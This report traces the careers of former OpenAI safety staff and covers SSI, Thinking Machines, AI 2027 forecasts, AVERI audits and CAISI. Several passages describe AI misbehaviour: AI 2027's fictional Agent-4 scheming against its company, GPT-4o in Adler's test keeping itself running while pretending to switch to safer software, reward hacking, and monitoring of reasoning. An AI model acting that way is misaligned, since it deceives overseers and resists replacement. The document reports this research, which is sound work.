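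Gross was SSI's first chief executive but stayed only a year. In June 2025 Meta reportedly tried and failed to buy the company, according to FutureSearch, a forecasting firm. Gross then left for Meta's superintelligence lab. Sutskever became chief executive and Levy became president.

SSI remained small. In July 2026, 33 people on LinkedIn listed it as their employer. A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported a staff of more than 50 in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv. The higher figure is more likely to be right, because people at a secretive company have reasons to leave it off their profiles.

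There is very little evidence that SSI became a refuge for OpenAI's safety researchers, though commentators often describe it as one. Sutskever is the only member of the Superalignment team whose move to SSI is on record. Levy also came from OpenAI, but he had worked on optimization, the mathematics of training models efficiently. Most of the Superalignment researchers whose later employers are known went to Anthropic. The press never named most of the team's final members, and SSI's website long carried little more than a mission statement and a way to apply for jobs. One or two of those members could therefore have joined SSI unnoticed, but a large group could hardly have done so at a company of about 50.

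### What SSI is researching

SSI published no research results in its first two years. The best evidence of its direction comes from Sutskever's interviews, especially Patel's *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), a long podcast conversation from that November. He said in it that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people". A model may do very well on problems like those in its training and then fail on a slightly different one that a person would find easy. Sutskever thought more data and computing power would still bring progress, but the next big advance would need new ideas.

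He also questioned the usual picture of AGI as a system that can do every job on release. The Decoder quotes his alternative, "a superintelligent 15-year-old that's very eager to go". This system would know fairly little at first but could learn any profession, mostly through trial and error in real work.

Sutskever has a reasonable argument that this is safety research. He suggested in the interview that many of the difficulties of alignment are failures of generalization. A model might learn what people value in the situations it trained on, then misapply what it learned in new ones. If so, a model that generalized as reliably as a person would be easier to align. The weak-to-strong paper he co-authored at OpenAI was also about generalization.

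But better generalization would make a model better at almost everything, including things nobody wants it to do. SSI treats safety and capabilities as one technical problem, so even its own staff might struggle to divide their work between the two. Outsiders have no papers, safety tests or compute figures to go on, so they can't tell whether safety research is nearly all of Sutskever's work or very little of it.

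His design also makes safety testing harder. Developers normally test a model before release, and people then use the same version that was tested. A system that keeps learning after release will change, so the original tests may no longer apply.

In August 2026, rumours spread that SSI was about to release its first model. Gavin Baker, whose firm had invested in SSI, said on a podcast that a launch was planned for that month. Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz, another SSI investor, wrote that he had access to what would be the year's most important new model, but he did not name the company behind it. Both men stood to gain from excitement about SSI.

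Globes reported that SSI's model could update its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, while reading a document. In an ordinary chatbot, the weights stay fixed after training, and the model loses new information when the conversation ends. Earlier attempts to train models continuously had sometimes erased their knowledge or weakened their safety training. Some of the experts Globes cited believed that SSI had solved this and that its model should be safer as a result. The article also reported doubts that SSI had built a safer model at all, and neither side had published any tests.

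According to FutureSearch, no launch followed, and Sutskever softened his original position against releasing anything before superintelligence. He had told Patel that there was value in letting the world see powerful AI and adapt to it gradually. SSI approached the end of 2026 with billions of dollars, much more compute on the way and a less strict plan, but no product or published safety result.

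### Weng at Thinking Machines

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 with Weng, John Schulman, Barret Zoph, Andrew Tulloch and Luke Metz, according to Built In's *Meet Thinking Machines Lab*. Schulman joined after six months at Anthropic. He and Weng had both led safety or alignment groups at OpenAI in 2024.

Thinking Machines raised close to $2 billion in its first months, at a valuation of $10 billion before the investment, according to Bloomberg's *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025). In its launch statement, the company promised to prevent misuse of its models while leaving users as much freedom as possible, to share its methods for building safe systems, and to help outside alignment researchers by giving them code, data and specifications of model behaviour.

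Thinking Machines did the most for outside researchers. Its first product, Tinker, lets customers train openly available models without running the hardware themselves. Sacra, an investment research firm, lists Redwood Research among the early users. Redwood is a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, and experiments of this kind often require training a model to misbehave. A service like Tinker makes that much easier for a small organisation.

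Schulman also worked with researchers at Anthropic on *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025). A model specification is a developer's document setting out how its models should behave. The researchers wrote a very large number of requests that forced a model to choose between two principles, such as being fair and helping a business make money, and gave them to twelve leading models. They looked for requests on which the models disagreed sharply, reasoning that a clear specification should produce consistent behaviour. They found more than 70,000, and many pointed to contradictions or gaps in the specifications. The paper is the clearest example of alignment research from anyone at Thinking Machines. Most of the company's own technical articles were about other subjects, such as cheaper training methods and making a model give the same answer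 each time it receives the same request.

Thinking Machines Lab released its first large model in July 2026. Its announcement, *Inkling* (2026), describes a system with 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active at a time, and gives the company's mission as "to build AI that extends human will and judgment". The announcement has a section on safety, and the company also published a model card, which describes the model's properties and the tests run on it.

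Anyone can download Inkling's weights, so safety researchers can look inside the model and retrain it in ways that the owners of closed models rarely allow. But the company cannot withdraw the model if someone finds a dangerous use for it, and a user with some technical skill can train away its refusals. This makes the launch promise to prevent misuse much harder to keep than it would be for a model that runs only on the company's servers. In June, Murati argued that there were too few structural checks on AI, according to *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product* (Dina, 2026).

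Weng's part in the company's safety work is hard to identify. Her best-documented writing on the subject after OpenAI appeared on her personal blog. Two weeks after leaving in November 2024, she published a long survey of reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well in training without doing what its developers wanted. In May 2025 she wrote about models that reason step by step before answering, including whether their written reasoning shows how they reached the answer. This matters because developers would like to monitor that reasoning for signs of bad intentions. Both articles are useful reviews of other people's research, but they are a small part of a company cofounder's work over twenty months.

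### Departures from Thinking Machines

The founding team broke up quickly. Tulloch left for Meta in the autumn of 2025. In January 2026 the company lost five people in a week, four of them to OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus*. They included Metz and the chief technology officer, Zoph, whom the company had fired.

Weng announced on 28 July 2026 that she was leaving Thinking Machines, two weeks after the release of Inkling. She wrote that she had been ill more often in the previous seven months than at any other time in her life, and that the workload had gone "beyond what my health can sustain physically". OpenAI confirmed the next day that she was returning (Constantin, 2026, *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days*). Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) adds that she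 wanted a more focused job than a cofounder's.

She returned to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. This differed from her old job as head of Safety Systems and did not appear to be safety work. OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework had classed fully automated AI research as a critical risk. By 2026 the company was working towards AI that could do more of its research, and it hired her to help. Given her background, she may well spend part of her time making the process safe. But OpenAI has not said so, and the job she left in 2024 is not enough reason to include her in a count of safety researchers.

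After Weng left, only two of the six founders, Murati and Schulman, were still at the company. By November about a third of the team had gone, some of them to Meta, according to Стаценко's Russian business report, *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*. The departures do not seem to have deterred investors. The company was preparing to raise about $5 billion at a $40 billion valuation, and Dina (2026), in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*, had reported in September that Nvidia might supply about half of the money.

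### Aschenbrenner's dismissal

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024 after accusing him of leaking information, but he and the company disagree about whether the alleged leak was the real reason.

He gave his account in a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel that June. In 2023 he had written an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop a foreign government from stealing its most important secrets. After a serious security incident some weeks later, he sent the memo to members of the board. He said that the company's leaders were angry and that he received a formal warning. When OpenAI dismissed him the next year, he said, the company told him the memo was why he was being fired rather than warned again.

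The alleged leak was a document about the safety and security measures needed on the way to AGI. Aschenbrenner said he had checked it for sensitive material before sharing it with three outside researchers for comments, which he described as normal practice at OpenAI. When he asked what was confidential in it, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028.

An OpenAI spokeswoman told The New York Times in July 2024 that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised but that they had not led to his departure. She also disputed his description of OpenAI's security, and said the company had dealt with the incident and told the board about it before he joined.

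The two accounts could both be partly true. OpenAI may have had a rule against sharing documents and enforced it more strictly against Aschenbrenner because he had annoyed its leaders. Neither the memo nor the shared document is public, so outsiders can't judge how sensitive they were. Aschenbrenner's account is more detailed, but he had an obvious interest in giving it, just as OpenAI did in denying that it had punished an employee for warning the board.

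### The essays and the fund

Two months after his dismissal, Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays of about 165 pages. It argued that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". He started from the growth of what he called effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the algorithms. Each was growing roughly threefold a year, so together they increased effective compute about tenfold a year. He thought that a few more years at that rate would produce another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and that the resulting systems could do the work of AI researchers.

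Companies could then run millions of copies of an automated researcher, which might fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. In one essay, Aschenbrenner explains why human feedback would fail for the resulting systems and proposes much the same remedies as the Superalignment team had, including automated alignment research. He thought the problem was solvable but feared that people would have to solve it very quickly. The later essays call for much tighter security at AI companies, an American lead over China, and eventually a government-run AGI project.

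Some people in the safety community thought these recommendations were dangerous. Gideon Futerman argued in *Against Aschenbrenner* (2024) that presenting AGI as a contest for national survival would make the race more likely and international cooperation harder. The objection is serious because Aschenbrenner himself argued that haste is what makes alignment so risky. He would reply that China will race in any case, and that a comfortable American lead would allow time for caution. The disagreement depends mostly on whether the American and Chinese governments could reach an agreement that each could trust the other to keep.

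The essays count as work on AI safety, though they are more strategy and advocacy than research. Aschenbrenner then worked mainly on the investment fund, also called Situational Awareness, which bets on the economic effects of AI. Its early backers included Gross, the SSI cofounder, and Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that the fund managed more than $1.5 billion.

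A regulatory filing for the end of 2025 listed about $5.5 billion in US securities. The figures can't be compared directly, because these filings count options at the full value of the underlying shares and omit cash and most private investments. The fund had clearly grown, but the filing does not show how much its clients had invested.

There is no public evidence that the fund does alignment research. The fund gave Aschenbrenner a financial interest in the subject of his essays. Many of its early investments were in suppliers of chips, electricity and data centres, which do well when AI developers expand quickly.

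## Nonprofits and independent work on forecasting, law, auditing and AI welfare

Like Aschenbrenner, Daniel Kokotajlo thought in 2024 that AGI might arrive in 2027, but he set up a nonprofit to study the question instead of an investment fund. Several others also chose organisations that don't build frontier models (the most capable models of their time). They worked on law, auditing AI companies and the possible welfare of AI systems, while a few former colleagues wrote on their own. All of them could now publish without asking OpenAI, but they could no longer see its unreleased models or internal decisions, and most had very little computing power.

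### From OpenAI to the AI Futures Project

Before OpenAI hired him, Kokotajlo was known for *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about AI that he published in August 2021. It got many things wrong, but it anticipated American restrictions on chip exports and models that reason in written steps, more than a year before ChatGPT. He had promised a sequel about 2027 and beyond, but it did not appear while he worked at OpenAI. His job there limited what he could say in public about the future, according to *Introducing AI 2027*, a post by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten.

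Work on a first draft began in January 2024, three months before Kokotajlo resigned, and he founded the AI Futures Project to finish it. In early December 2026 the organisation listed seven staff on its website, two of them mainly in management and operations, with Kokotajlo as executive director. Most of its money came from the philanthropic Survival and Flourishing Fund and one large individual donor.

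### Writing AI 2027

The sequel appeared in April 2025 as *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025). Eli Lifland has one of the best records in a large public forecasting competition. Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean worked on the research, and Alexander rewrote the text to make it readable.

The team wrote the story one period at a time, starting with mid-2025 and asking what would follow from each period. They had no particular ending in mind, and when they reached one, they discarded the draft and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people. The first ending they finished was the "race" ending, in which AI wipes out humanity. They then wrote a more hopeful "slowdown" branch from roughly the same starting point.

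Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that a scenario this detailed is almost certain to be wrong in its details. He recalled giving only about a 10 or 20% chance to its account of the AIs' eventual goals, because an AI's exact goals are hard to predict.

AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses its own models to speed up its research. It measures the speedup with a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI.

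| Date in the scenario | State of OpenBrain's AI | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 codes well but needs careful management | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 nearly matches the best human research engineers | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 outdoes the best human coders | 4 |
| June 2027 | Most human researchers can no longer contribute usefully | 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human | 50 |
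| December 2027 | AI far exceeds the best humans at every cognitive task | Not given |

The multiplier in March is surprisingly low, given that OpenBrain is running 200,000 copies of Agent-3 by then, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. It is low because experiments still need chips and time, and Agent-3 is not yet very good at deciding which ones are worth running. The multiplier also leaves out growth in computing power, which accounted for about half of AI progress and which the AIs can't immediately speed up, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress only about five times as fast.

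AI 2027 dates its later milestones by estimating how long human researchers alone would take to get from each one to the next, then shortening that time according to how much AI is expected to help. Small changes in the assumed speedups can shift the later dates a lot, and AI 2027 says progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than it depicts.

AI 2027 also contains a fictional trial of the Superalignment team's plan. In April 2027, OpenBrain's safety researchers follow the "Leike & Sutskever (2023) playbook". They try to align Agent-3 with existing methods, including weak-to-strong generalization, then check the result, then use Agent-3 to help align its successor. The alignment partly works. Agent-3 is not plotting against the company, but it has learned to do what looks good to its supervisors. The check is inconclusive, because Agent-3's behaviour fits both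 an honest model and one that is waiting for an opportunity. OpenBrain uses it to help align Agent-4 anyway, and Agent-4 turns out to be willing to scheme against the company.

AI 2027 describes how Kokotajlo thinks the programme that Leike took to Anthropic might fail, but a story cannot show that it will. The weak point it identifies is that a company under competitive pressure may treat an inconclusive test as good enough. The outcome also depends on a technical guess that by spring 2027, OpenBrain's models will reason in long strings of numbers that people cannot read, instead of in words. AI 2027 says that if the AIs that automate research still think mostly in honest English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the outlook will be better.

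### Slower, then faster

The year in the title *AI 2027* was the forecasters' mode, the single most likely year for AGI to arrive, though many readers took it as a prediction that AGI would arrive then. Their medians, the dates by which they gave AGI an even chance of having arrived, were later because they thought it might take decades. In April 2025 Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. In a funding appeal on Manifund, *AI Futures Project*, the group said it might add an ending with longer timelines to make its uncertainty clearer.

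When the group published a new forecasting model at the end of 2025, The Guardian and other newspapers compared the mode of the old forecast with the medians of the new one, which made the revision look larger than it was. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) corrected the error and set out both men's forecasts since 2018, when Kokotajlo's median was about 2070.

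| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028, from late 2029 | Earlier by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In these forecasts, AGI means an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is a stricter test than the one in OpenAI's charter. Automated Coder is an earlier milestone, reached when the leading AI company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports the April move to earlier dates.

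The group also checked its scenario against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that the measurable quantities were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. By August the figure was 70–90%. Kokotajlo used 75% to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive. The scenario, published in April 2025, had placed that milestone about 1.75 years later, at the start of 2027. At 75% of the scenario's pace, it would take 1.75 / 0.75 = 2.33 years, or until mid-2027.

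The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions, and it acknowledged that the result depended on which metrics it chose and how it combined them. It also reported some clear misses. In the scenario, China's leaders merged the country's AI projects in mid-2026, but there was no sign that this had happened. Public attention to AI had also not risen in the survey the project chose to measure it.

The August forecasts, in Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, introduced a simpler way to predict the Automated Coder. It starts from uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the authors subtracted 1 and assumed that the remainder doubles at regular intervals:

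months to go = doubling time × log₂[(final uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1)]

Kokotajlo put the present uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the final uplift at 20. The uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. This gave a date of May 2028. His overall forecast was six months earlier because he based it on a fuller model and other evidence.

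The present uplift was hard to measure. A study by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought this was too low, because programmers who found AI most useful were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees had put their own uplift at about 4 on average, though people may well overestimate how much their tools help them. With Kokotajlo's other numbers unchanged, a present uplift of 1.2 gives a date of spring 2029, and 4 gives autumn 2027. Uncertainty about this one input therefore moves the date by more than a year and a half, even if the assumption of steady doubling is right.

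### The update of November 2026

Three months later the group moved its forecast dates much earlier. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. By that measure, the real world was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November.

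All the authors now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. They defined this as when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually everything before 2028. In January, Kokotajlo had given even odds of that happening by December 2030.

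The new forecast relies heavily on METR's report about one company, which the forecasters called their single biggest source of evidence. They had not worked out why their own model missed the acceleration, which is a reason to be wary of its next predictions. But they also tried simpler methods. Extending the recent trend in research skill gave the second half of 2027, and extending programmers' own estimates of uplift gave mid-2028. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, although several of these methods rely on information from Anthropic and would share any errors in it. Mowshowitz (2026) surveyed the reactions in *Quickly, There’s No Time* and found many sceptics, as well as other forecasters who had shortened their timelines.

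Leaving OpenAI gave Kokotajlo less access to evidence he needs. Much of his forecast depends on how much AI is speeding up research inside the leading companies. OpenAI employees can see some of that every day, while he has to wait for staff surveys and METR's findings. But he could not publish the sequel while he worked at OpenAI.

The group has also moved from forecasting to advocacy. *AI 2027* was explicitly "not a recommendation or exhortation". In July 2026 six authors, including Kokotajlo and Larsen, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which recommends delaying superintelligence until 2040. The plan would slow research, make AI companies more transparent and spread power among more companies and countries, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). Vice President JD Vance had read the earlier scenario, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee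 that September. A group asking for a slowdown has some motive to make the danger look close. But this group spent most of 2025 publicly moving its forecasts to later dates, which it would have kept quiet about if it cared only about campaigning.

### Why Brundage left

Miles Brundage's October 2024 essay, *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, gives the fullest account of why a policy researcher might prefer to work outside an AI company. His first reason was time and freedom to publish. OpenAI had become so prominent, and people examined its publications from so many angles, that he found it hard to write about everything he thought important. He accepted that a company needs some limits and had helped write OpenAI's policies on them, but said that "for me the constraints have become too much".

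When Brundage left OpenAI, Fortune recalled that Altman had criticised Helen Toner, while she was on the board, for coauthoring a safety paper that implicitly found fault with the company.

Brundage also wanted to be less biased. He wrote that it was difficult to be impartial about a company while working with its people every day, and that outsiders were right to question policy ideas from someone with a financial interest in them. He added that warnings about AI advancing quickly sounded like marketing when they came from industry. Finally, he had already told OpenAI's executives and board most of what he thought they should do to prepare for AGI. His team closed as he left, but he does not give that as a reason in his essay.

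He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI, but he did not leave in protest. He thought OpenAI's leaders would agree with him, and he still encouraged most people who had the chance to work there to take it. He also expected policy research to benefit more from independence than technical safety work would. That fits where the alignment researchers went. Most of those whose later jobs are known joined another developer, where they could still train and study large models.

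He knew he would lose some information about the newest systems. He judged that the public evidence was enough to justify urgency, and that companies' internal systems were not far ahead of the ones they sold. That view was fair in 2024 but looked much weaker by late 2026, when the biggest question in Kokotajlo's forecasts was what AI was doing inside Anthropic.

OpenAI offered to fund Brundage's next venture and to provide free use of its models and early access to new ones. OpenAI would have had no right to review what he published. He had not decided whether to accept. Accepting would have restored some of the access he was giving up, but it would also have made him dependent on a company he meant to scrutinise.

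### AVERI and outside audits

Brundage cofounded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in 2025. It wants independent auditors to check AI developers' claims about safety and security, using information that the companies do not make public. These auditors would see much of what Brundage saw as an OpenAI employee.

AVERI launched publicly on 15 January 2026. By then it had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, enough for 14 staff over two years, according to *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026). It launched with about half that many staff. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage named six colleagues and listed funders including Halcyon Futures, Fathom, Coefficient Giving and the AI Underwriting Company, a specialised insurer. No donor gave most of the money. Some non-executive employees of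 frontier AI companies also donated, and Brundage told Kahn that they "would love to see more accountability".

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Amazon and Thinking Machines Lab had all offered AVERI free credits to use their models. The credits help a small institute run tests, but they do not give it the confidential information its audits would require.

Its main output at launch was a long paper on auditing, which Brundage wrote with more than 30 researchers. The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels. At Level 1, outsiders run some tests with limited access, which is roughly what AI companies already allow. Level 4 would give enough certainty for governments to rely on it in an international treaty. The levels matter because a company can truthfully say outsiders have tested its model even if they had very little access.

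AVERI's staff also helped write the first standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations. Brundage called it an early "bronze standard" and wanted a much more detailed one. It would cover questions such as when auditors should learn how a company trained its model and whether they should have to work on the company's premises. AVERI planned some trial audits but did not intend to become an auditing firm.

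It is difficult to get AI companies to agree to audits. Brundage hoped that insurers, investors and large customers would demand them even if governments did not. A corporate customer might well refuse to buy an unaudited model, but it would probably care most about whether the product works reliably, and a model that works well for customers could still be dangerous when its developer uses it. Insurers similarly overlook the worst outcomes, because no policy can pay out for them. Private pressure therefore seems more likely to produce audits of ordinary product safety than of the risks that AGI safety staff worked on.

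Auditors are also scarce. They need to understand both the technology and its regulation, and Kahn pointed out that the companies they would audit can pay them far more. Brundage's answer was to assemble mixed teams from accounting firms, cybersecurity companies, safety nonprofits and universities. He was still leading AVERI in mid-2026, when the research training programme MATS used its page *Patricia Paskov & Miles Brundage (AVERI)* to invite fellows to apply to work with him.

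### Law and AI welfare

Cullen O'Keefe joined the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank that studies how the law should deal with advanced AI, and became its director of research. He probably lost the least of all the departing researchers by leaving, because legal research doesn't require chips or access to unreleased models.

One of his main works there is *Law-Following AI* (2025), a law review article with three coauthors about AI agents that carry out tasks by themselves. Laws work partly because people sometimes refuse illegal orders. An official who wants to spy on opponents needs help from staff, and some will refuse. AI agents trained only to obey would remove that check. The article proposes that developers build agents to refuse orders that would break important laws, and describes this as especially pressing for agents that governments use. One difficulty is that lawyers often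 disagree about what the law requires, so somebody has to decide whose reading the agent follows.

After the AGI Readiness team closed, Rosie Campbell no longer saw a place at OpenAI for her research on subjects such as digital sentience. She joined Eleos AI Research, a small nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that matter morally. She was its managing director in 2025.

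That year Eleos assessed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 before its release, mostly by interviewing the model, and Anthropic published a summary of the results. The model's statements about its own consciousness varied a good deal depending on how the interviewer framed the question, so such statements are poor evidence for or against consciousness. The work also shows that a nonprofit can sometimes study an unreleased model, but only if the developer gives it access.

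### Working alone

Neither Steven Adler nor Richard Ngo set up an organisation. Adler started a newsletter about AI safety and ran small experiments. In one, in 2025, he told OpenAI's GPT-4o that it was running safety software and gave it the chance to let a safer program take over. It often kept itself in place and only pretended to make the switch. Anyone with a paid account could repeat the test, which is a strength, but outsiders can't look inside the model or find out which part of its training produced the behaviour. Ngo turned to theoretical work, which needs little more than time, on how to describe intelligent agents, including agents made up of smaller ones.

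Less is known about the later careers of Gretchen Krueger and William Saunders, whose employers in 2026 are not established. Both continued to criticise OpenAI after leaving. Krueger called on the company to be more accountable and transparent, and Saunders joined Kokotajlo in warning of a "reckless" race for dominance, according to Slashdot's *Ex-OpenAI Staffers File Amicus Brief Opposing the Company's For-Profit Transition* (2025).

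### The twelve former employees in court

On 11 April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked a federal judge to let them file a friend-of-the-court brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Such briefs let people who are not parties to a case offer the judge information. Goldman reported that Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard, filed the request for them.

Musk was suing over OpenAI's plan to restructure its business, which a nonprofit controlled. The former employees argued that taking control away from the nonprofit would contradict the company's mission and charter, and would betray the staff and donors who had joined or given money because of those commitments. They wanted the judge to let the case go ahead, according to MLex's *Former OpenAI employees say Microsoft, OpenAI should face Musk's US lawsuit* (2025).

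Of the twelve signatories, Kokotajlo by then ran the AI Futures Project, Campbell was at Eleos, Todor Markov was at Anthropic, and Adler and Ngo worked independently. Krueger, Saunders, Carroll Wainwright, Jeffrey Wu and Jacob Hilton also signed. Less than two weeks later, Adler, Kokotajlo, Krueger and Hilton signed an open letter against the restructuring, Fortune reported. A year earlier, some of them might have lost their OpenAI equity for criticizing the company publicly.

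The departures did not break up the group entirely. The brief is consistent with Kokotajlo's description of people leaving one by one, since people who resign separately can still organise later. Hilton, who signed, had left before 2024, while Sutskever, Leike and Brundage did not sign. The signatories agreed on a question of corporate control, but not necessarily on how to make AI safe. Markov worked for a company that was building frontier models, while Kokotajlo had just published a scenario in which a similar company loses control of its models.

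## Government posts and evidence given to lawmakers

Of the 23 people publicly named as leaving OpenAI's safety and policy teams in 2024, only Collin Burns seems to have taken a government job. He got it in April 2026, after more than a year at Anthropic, and lost it within days. The true number could be slightly higher, because the later employers of several people, including Jeffrey Wu and Gretchen Krueger, are unclear.

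### Officials who had left OpenAI earlier

The number can look larger because three well-known officials had also worked at OpenAI. All of them left before 2024.

| Person | Left OpenAI | Next known employer | Government post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | 2019 | DeepMind | Research director, then chief scientist, at the UK AI Security Institute, from April 2024 |
| Paul Christiano | 2021 | Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit he founded | Head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, from April 2024 |
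| Jade Leung | 2023 | UK AI Security Institute | Chief technology officer there, from 2023 |
| Collin Burns | 2024 | Anthropic | Director of CAISI for a few days in April 2026 |

Christiano and Irving started their government jobs in the same month that Daniel Kokotajlo and Cullen O'Keefe resigned from OpenAI, which explains some of the confusion. But Christiano had left OpenAI three years earlier, and Irving almost five. Only Leung moved directly from OpenAI to a government.

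### Burns's appointment and removal

The US Commerce Department set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, under President Biden, to test advanced models. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The agency has little power to compel developers. An executive order asks them to submit new models for review but does not require it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*), so CAISI depends on their cooperation. It also needs staff who understand what they are testing.

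Burns was an obvious candidate on technical grounds. He had led the weak-to-strong experiments at OpenAI, and his LinkedIn profile listed him on Anthropic's technical staff from December 2024, according to Hansen's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*.

Coming from Anthropic was a political disadvantage at the time. Talks between the company and the Pentagon over using its AI in classified work had broken down early in 2026. Anthropic would not let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) notes that this label is usually reserved for foreign adversaries. The government had not cut ties with the company completely, though. Mitchell cited a report that the National Security Agency was using Mythos Preview,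 a model Anthropic had given to only about 40 organisations.

The Washington Post reported on 24 April 2026 that the White House had forced Burns out. According to Hansen's summary of the story, officials asked him to resign once the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. He had held the job for four days. Nimitz Tech's *Weekly 04-27-2026* (2026), a policy newsletter, adds that a lack of internal vetting contributed.

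The Commerce Department described the same events without mentioning Anthropic or the White House. An official told Mitchell that the department thanked Burns for his willingness to serve but had "decided to move in a different direction". By this account, Burns was still in onboarding when the department chose Chris Fall instead. Mitchell's article originally stated that Burns would leave CAISI, but that wording has since been removed, according to a note at the end. The change fits the department's position that he had never fully taken up the post.

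The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A new director could easily still be completing paperwork on his fourth day, so whether Burns lost a job or only an offer may depend on when the job is considered to have started. The important difference is that the Post gave a reason and the department did not, though the department's statement to Mitchell did not deny the Post's explanation.

The Post's version would also explain the sudden reversal, which the department's version does not. Burns's time at Anthropic was no secret, and Commerce must have known about it when it chose him. A sudden reversal would be expected if the White House objected and nobody there had checked the appointment beforehand. This is an inference, and the evidence for the White House's motive comes mainly from one newspaper's reporting. Burns's next job is not established.

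### CAISI after Burns

Fall had a more conventional background for a senior federal scientist. He directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a nonprofit that does technical research. He had also worked at the Office of Naval Research and in the White House science office. A Commerce spokesperson said he would bring "the scientific leadership needed" to evaluate frontier models.

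Fall resigned on 20 July 2026, after three months. The department gave no reason, and a spokesperson for Trump declined to comment, according to Quartz (2026). A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment had always been temporary. The department's April statement had called Fall "the next Director" without mentioning this, so either it left out an important fact or the official was trying to make an early exit look planned. Arvind Raman, who had become head of CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, three weeks earlier, took over as acting director. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks.

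In August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked the Commerce secretary to justify several reported actions by 1 September. Khanna (2026) cited press reports that the White House had ousted Fall as well as Burns, that CAISI had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies, and that it had been blocked from publishing assessments of models. Khanna is a political opponent of the administration, and his claim about Fall is less well supported than the one about Burns.

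His letter also contains evidence that the agency's technical staff were still doing useful work. In July CAISI and the UK institute had tested Kimi K3, a powerful Chinese model, and their published results showed that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

The agency still had no permanent director in November. In *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, Garance Burke wrote that the agency had stopped publishing its research. It also had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". Two former officials told her that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, although CAISSI is part of the Commerce Department. Both spoke on condition of anonymity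 to protect people who still worked there. The White House did not answer her specific questions about the agency.

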